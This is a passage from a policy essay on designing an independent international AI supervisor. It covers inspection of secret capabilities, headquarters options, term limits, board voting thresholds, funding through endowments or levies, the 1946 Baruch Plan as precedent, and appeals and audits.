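A newer conflict concerns cryptography. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. In it, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.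 They had restricted access to the findings, they said, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Secrecy gives software makers time to repair a weakness before criminals can use it. But banks and governments in other countries may rely on the same cryptography, and the NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign governments. Those governments would want to know whether the agency was repairing the weakness or using it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

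If an international inspector asked whether a new American AI model could break a widely used cipher, and the NSA said the answer was secret, no existing treaty would give her a right to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent for a future treaty. During a challenge inspection, the host state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Someone inspecting AI would learn little from a logged-off computer, so she would depend almost entirely on those other means.

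She could ask a national body with security clearance, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to run an agreed test and report only the result, but the inspected government would then be vouching for itself. In this case even a one-word answer would be dangerous, because hackers would learn from a "yes" that the code was breakable. She might do better to ask about precautions, such as who can use the model, how the company protects its parameters from theft and whether anyone has warned the makers of the affected software. If the NSA refused to answer these questions too, she could still demand the right, which METR has at Anthropic, to state publicly that information is missing and how this affects her conclusions. The treaty could also require her to record the model as unverified, so that a claim of secrecy would never count as compliance.

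### Shanghai, Washington or the United Nations

A supervisor could grow out of WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. China has no veto there, but as host it could refuse visas or pressure local staff. The larger problem would be access to American models. Anthropic already refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports to China because he thinks they let democracies negotiate over AI safety from a position of strength. His company seems unlikely to send sensitive training data to an office in Shanghai, and the US government seems unlikely to allow it.

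An American-led group of allies, by contrast, would be close to most of the leading companies and experts, and Washington might share information with allies that it would never share with Beijing. But the United States would also be home to most of the companies under inspection. It has sanctioned ICC judges, and it might respond to an unwelcome finding in the same way. China could dismiss any finding against its own developers as partisan, much as Russia can dismiss the reports of the team that replaced the North Korea panel.

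The United Nations has the broadest membership, but Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026) questions whether a body in which open societies compete with state-controlled ones can easily stay neutral. It also warns that the UN and an alliance of democracies could set separate, parallel rules. A UN supervisor would more likely be unable to act against either of the two leading states than end up serving one of them.

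A UN body in New York would need American visas for its foreign staff and delegates, a problem that led the members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) to move their annual assembly to The Hague. Choosing Vienna or Geneva would avoid the visa problem, but being based in Europe has not protected the ICC from American financial sanctions.

Which body is best depends on the work. An American-led group could compare testing methods without China, and WAICO could train officials without the United States. If the two powers wanted a body to check them both, the most plausible arrangement would be a UN body in a third country, because neither would trust one based in the other's territory. Its inspectors would still need a visa from Washington or Beijing each time they visited a data centre.

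## Safeguards for independence, and what they cost

Even with a neutral headquarters, a state could still remove the head of an AI supervisor, withhold money or delete a sentence from a report. The founding treaty could protect against each of these, but every protection has a drawback.

| Safeguard | Pressure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A single fixed term | An official softens findings to win reappointment | Members lose good officials as well as bad ones |
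| Removal only for cause | A state organises a dismissal over an unwelcome decision | An incompetent official may stay for years |
| Screening by an independent committee | Governments nominate weak or loyal candidates | Somebody has to choose the committee |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Experts favour an employer or a government | Fewer people qualify |
| Guaranteed publication | Delegates or managers suppress or alter a report | Mistakes and dangerous details may get out |
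| Separation of findings from decisions | Governments deny a fact to avoid acting on it | Governments may accept the fact and do nothing |

### Terms of office and appointments

The best evidence for single terms comes from the European Court of Human Rights. Each member state has one judge there, who also sits on cases against that state. Until 2010 judges could seek another term, so they had a reason to please the government that might nominate them again. Since then they have served a single nine-year term. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) compares the separate opinions that judges wrote before and after the change. Judges with a single term wrote more opinions criticising their own state and fewer defending it. They also wrote more opinions overall, which might explain some of the extra criticism but not the drop in defences.

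Cilevičs (2014), in *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights*, warned that governments might keep some leverage over judges who would leave the court before retirement age, because some former judges had struggled to find suitable work. Similarly, the head of an AI supervisor might be tempted to favour a company she inspects if she hopes to work there later. A generous pension and a ban on working in the industry for several years after leaving office would reduce that temptation.

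One advantage of renewable terms is that governments can reward good work. Hermansen and Naurin, in *Shaping the Bench*, studied reappointments to the EU's Court of Justice and found that governments considered both a judge's influence on the court and their ideology. Secret voting did not protect judges whose views their governments disliked.

A fixed term gives a director little protection if members can end it early, as they did with José Bustani. His dismissal stood for 15 months before a tribunal set it aside. A treaty could bar members from removing the director unless an independent tribunal had found serious misconduct. The tribunal would need a short deadline and the power to suspend the director during the case, because a director who was selling secrets, for example, could otherwise continue until the ruling.

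Governments' choice of appointees also needs some check. In the EU, the Article 255 panel, made up of seven senior lawyers, gives an opinion on every nominee to the Court of Justice. Agence Europe's *Since 2010, the Article 255 Committee has issued an unfavourable opinion* (2020) reports that the panel had objected to 21 of 101 candidates for a first term, and that governments had always followed its opinions. It had not objected to anyone seeking reappointment. The panel can therefore keep out unqualified people, but it cannot choose who is nominated instead, so a government can replace a weak loyalist with a competent one.

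The panel has its own accountability problems. It shows its opinions only to the member states, which led a transparency group to complain to the European Ombudsman, according to Hay Derecho's *Secrecy around EU Judges selection challenged in complaint to EU Ombudsman* (2017). The Article 255 panel's *Seventh Activity Report* (2022) explains its procedures to candidates and citizens, but outsiders cannot learn why it rejected a particular person. In *Opinions of the 255 Committee on the suitability of the candidates*, a law professor who later requested the opinions cited leading scholars who thought the panel might have exceeded its powers.

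### Keeping governments out of the findings

Governments will find it harder to reject a finding they helped write, but they may also weaken it. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues concluded that no single institution could both secure governments' support and keep them from weakening the findings. They proposed two separate assessments.

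| | UN assessment | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | Scientists and member states together | Independent academics |
| Subject | Many risks and benefits of AI | Risks from the most advanced AI |
| Timing | Every few years | At least once a year |
| Main strength | Acceptance by governments | Speed and technical depth |

The two groups would share advisers and information, but neither would have to wait for the other to publish. A dispute among governments could then delay the UN's assessment without stopping the independent scientists from publishing theirs.

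A UN committee on atomic radiation already reaches its conclusions without government approval, although governments supply data and review drafts. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this arrangement would work as well for AI. Radiation science changes slowly, the committee does not address economic benefits or safety standards, and only 31 countries sit on it.

Pouget and colleagues also struggled to find a host for the independent assessment. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored best on independence, but it depends on funding for individual projects. The network of national AI institutes had closer links to the technology but too few member countries. The UN's present panel departs from their advice to involve member states more deeply, because its members serve as individuals.

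Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine both aims in one institution. They wrote their proposal at Oxford while governments were still negotiating over the UN panel. It would work as follows:

1. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts, would write a report every six months and publish it as a preliminary draft.
2. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would combine this work into a yearly report.
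3. A council of 40 states would review the yearly report. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text itself would take a two-thirds majority.
4. The council would approve the report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds.

The footnotes let an unhappy government show its voters that it objected, without changing the main text. The international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio led for the British government is a small precedent. Ireland's representative published a dissent calling the tone of the interim version "excessively negative", but Bengio kept editorial control.

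The preliminary drafts probably offer more protection than the footnotes. Once the experts' version is public, readers can see what the council has changed, whereas readers of the *Doing Business* ranking could not see what had been altered.

The voting rule stops a few states from rewriting the report, but it also lets a minority block its approval. In a council of 40, changing a sentence and approving the report each take 27 votes, so 14 states could withhold approval from the whole document. The treaty should require the experts' text to be published on a fixed date, with or without the council's approval.

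The council would also approve the experts, whose two-year terms would be renewable. An expert who wanted a second term would have the same reason to be careful as a Strasbourg judge before 2010. A single term of four or five years would be safer, though some experts might not be able to spare that much time from their regular jobs.

The Oxford proposal would exclude from the main committee anyone who works for a government or a company, or who earns significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could serve, including a researcher who left an AI company last month and hopes to return in two years. A waiting period would solve that problem but would rule out some of the people who know the newest models best. To draw on that knowledge, Morse and colleagues would let each working group include up to three experts with ties to industry.

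The evidence for such rules is weaker than the evidence for single terms. A strict rule would exclude some honest people, perhaps including some of METR's reviewers, but would make it easier for a suspicious government to trust the findings.

An inspectorate that publishes its findings automatically needs one exception, for details that would help criminals. The treaty could let the inspected government argue for withholding such details, but require a reviewer from outside that country to agree before the supervisor withheld them. The supervisor would also have to mark every omission.

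### Votes on a 36-member board

ICAO's council has 36 members. Suppose an AI supervisor has a board of the same size, and its scientists report that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If every member votes, the voting rule determines how many states it takes to block the finding.

| Rule | States needed to stop the finding |
|---|---|
| The board must approve by consensus | 1 |
| Two-thirds must approve | 13 |
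| The finding stands unless two-thirds reject it | 24 |

Approval by two-thirds of the 36 states requires 24 votes, so 13 states can block it. Under the last rule, a powerful state that disliked the finding would have to persuade 23 others to reject it.

Consensus is hard to reach even when nobody is trying to obstruct the work. If each of the 36 states independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a finding, all of them would accept it just 16% of the time (0.95^36).

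The treaty also has to specify how to count abstentions. Suppose 16 of the 36 member states abstain because they don't want to offend anyone. If rejecting a finding takes two-thirds of the votes cast, 14 of the remaining 20 states can overturn it. If it takes two-thirds of all members, rejection needs 24 votes, so the remaining 20 states can't overturn the finding.

This protection would also preserve a mistaken finding, even if 23 of the 36 states had good reasons to reject it. That is tolerable if the finding only informs governments, but much harder to defend if the finding automatically shuts down a company's model. The board should therefore have to vote separately on any penalty.

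### Paying for the supervisor

Suppose the supervisor has a yearly budget of $500 million and its largest contributor owes 22%, the share the United States paid at the OPCW. If that state withholds its contribution, the supervisor loses $110 million a year. Under a rule like the IAEA's, the state would keep its vote until it owed two years' contributions, or $220 million. If it left permanently, the other members would have to pay 28% more to fill the gap.

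A reserve of $220 million would keep the inspectors at work for those two years. If the supervisor saved 5% of its budget each year, it would need almost nine years to build it. A reserve gives the members time to find other money, but it cannot permanently replace the contributions of a state that never returns.

An endowment can keep governments from using funding to influence a supervisory body. The Caribbean Court of Justice has one because people feared that governments paying the judges could press them for favourable judgments, according to the court's *CCJ Trust Fund*. The Jamaica Observer (2003) reported that the region's development bank planned to borrow about $100 million for the fund and that the court expected to spend $5.6 million a year. The CCJ Trust Fund's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) gives an average return of 5.9% a year since 2005. By then the fund had paid out more than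 its original capital.

At the ratio planned for the Caribbean court, a $500 million budget would require an endowment of about $8.9 billion, so governments would have to provide almost 18 years' budget in advance. Replacing only the largest payer's contribution would take about $2 billion. The endowment could also lose value. The CCJ Trust Fund's *Annual Report 2022* (2024) records a loss of 10.6% in a single year, which would be about $950 million for an $8.9 billion fund. In 2018 the court's fund shrank from $90.7 million to $78.2 million through investment losses and $7.6 million in payouts, according to the CCJ Trust Fund's *2018 Annual Report* (2021).

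A levy on large computing facilities would avoid the need for so much capital. If these facilities contained 10 million advanced chips and their owners paid $50 a year for each, the levy would raise the whole $500 million. But a company with two million chips would then pay $100 million, nearly as much as the largest state in the first example. Ordering that company to shut down its chips would cut the supervisor's income by a fifth. The supervisor's managers would also have a financial reason to let the industry grow, and the company could delay payment during an awkward inspection.

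Governments could collect the levy and pass it on, but the supervisor might then depend more on one state. If the United States had 75% of the chips, in line with its share of supercomputing power, it would collect $375 million of the $500 million. A cap on the income from any one company or country would reduce this dependence, although other members would have to make up the difference.

A reserve combined with an endowment of about $2 billion seems the most practical choice. It would protect the supervisor from its largest payer while leaving the other members some control over the budget.

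### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international body with extraordinary power and no veto. The idea came from a group of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, not just inspect them. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to negotiate for the United States, added penalties to the plan.

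Baruch presented the plan to the 12 members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, published in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority should:

- own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security;
- license and inspect all other atomic work;
- have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise misuse;
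- help countries to use atomic energy peacefully.

Ownership would have made inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know at once that something was wrong.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, and he insisted that no state should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its advantage in stages. It would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and shared all its knowledge.

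Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and enforcement measures afterwards, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear being outvoted, since Poland was its only ally on the Commission. Even under a two-thirds rule, the two would have needed three more votes to block a decision. In March 1947 Gromyko said that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions and that his country could not count on its goodwill, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. The Americans thought abolishing the veto would free the Authority from obstruction, while the Soviet government thought it would put the Authority in the hands of America's friends.

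The two sides were closer to agreement on inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. In December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors should follow their own rules and make some decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the only major disagreement left was over the veto on punishments.

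On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. When states founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it much weaker powers than the plan had proposed, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* notes.

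### Would the strongest states join?

The more power and independence a body has, the more a strong state gives up by joining it. The Baruch Plan fits this pattern but does not prove it, because the plan might have failed even if Baruch had accepted the veto. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned it. The United States would not give up its own bombs without adequate controls. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, called the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

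Time's *Atomic Age* described him as treating the slightest suggested change as an outrage, which did not make agreement easier. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review also think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and they warn that an AI agreement that froze one country's advantage would look just as unfair. China has a very similar objection to limits that would stop its companies from catching up.

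AI may be harder to give up than the bomb was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. AI also has far more commercial uses than atomic energy had in 1946. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argued that there was no political appetite for an AI agency nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. The Norwegian and Finnish call has since shown some interest, though not from the two leading states.

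The partial agreement of 1946 suggests a compromise. Gromyko was willing to let inspectors decide some matters by majority but not to let a majority punish his country. He may not have been sincere, since he gave up nothing by agreeing to inspections while the rest of the plan was stalled. An AI treaty could still divide decisions this way, letting inspectors publish their findings without anyone's permission but requiring the consent of both the United States and China for penalties against either.

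Each country would then be safe from punishment by a hostile majority, but could not expect the supervisor to punish its rival. A finding of a serious violation could still have consequences if the treaty released the other country from its own promises. The Commission's 1946 report similarly noted that a grave violation might give rise to a right of self-defence.

This compromise would not satisfy a government that opposes even an advisory body, as the United States did when it voted against the UN's scientific panel. The founders could start without such a government and invite it to join later, but until it joined, the supervisor would have no right to enter that country's laboratories. They could instead persuade it to join by offering a veto over findings, but the supervisor might then never be able to report that country's violations. The first option seems better for a body that mainly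 produces trustworthy evidence. The second might be acceptable for an emergency hotline, which is useful only if both rivals are on it.

### Correcting an independent supervisor

Independent bodies make mistakes too. The Strasbourg court combines very high independence with limited accountability, according to *Judicial Self-Government and the Sui Generis Case of the European Court*. An AI supervisor that can restrict models could do much more immediate damage than a court that hears cases after the event. For example, it could wrongly conclude that a company's new model can carry out a cyberattack unaided and order the company to withdraw it.

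The company could appeal to a court. Judges could check whether the supervisor had stayed within its mandate, followed its own testing rules and given the company a chance to reply. They would be less able to judge the quality of the test, but they could order different experts to repeat it. The treaty would have to specify whether the model stays off the market during the appeal. Suspending the order would give every company a reason to appeal, but an innocent company might lose a great deal of money if the order stayed in force, so the court should be able to award compensation.

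The court would also have to rule quickly. Bustani waited 15 months for his judgment. At the rate of progress described earlier, the computation needed to reach a given ability would fall by about three-quarters in that time. A ruling that slow would be nearly useless to a company whose model was already out of date.

External auditors could look for errors in findings that nobody had appealed. If one evaluation in ten was wrong, auditors who repeated 20 chosen at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one bad result. If only one in a hundred was wrong, the chance would be 18%. An audit of this size would therefore usually detect careless methods but miss rare mistakes. The auditors should publish their conclusions and have no power to change the supervisor's findings, or a government could pressure them instead of the supervisor.

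A sunset clause, under which a power expires unless members renew it, guards against powers that turn out to be harmful or unnecessary. Russia's vetoes over Syria and North Korea show the danger of such a clause when one state can block renewal. On a 36-member board, a simple majority of 19 should be enough to renew. The clause could also apply only to the most intrusive powers. For example, the right to license training might expire after five years while inspections and publication continued. This would reassure people who fear that a limited supervisor could gradually become too powerful.

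Recall is the most direct remedy and the easiest to abuse. If 24 of the 36 members lost confidence in the director, they could ask a tribunal to remove her, but they would have to prove misconduct or serious incompetence. An unpopular finding would not be enough. They could also recall a finding by sending it to a new group of scientists. The supervisor would publish both reports, so anyone could see whether the second group had corrected a mistake or yielded to pressure from the board.
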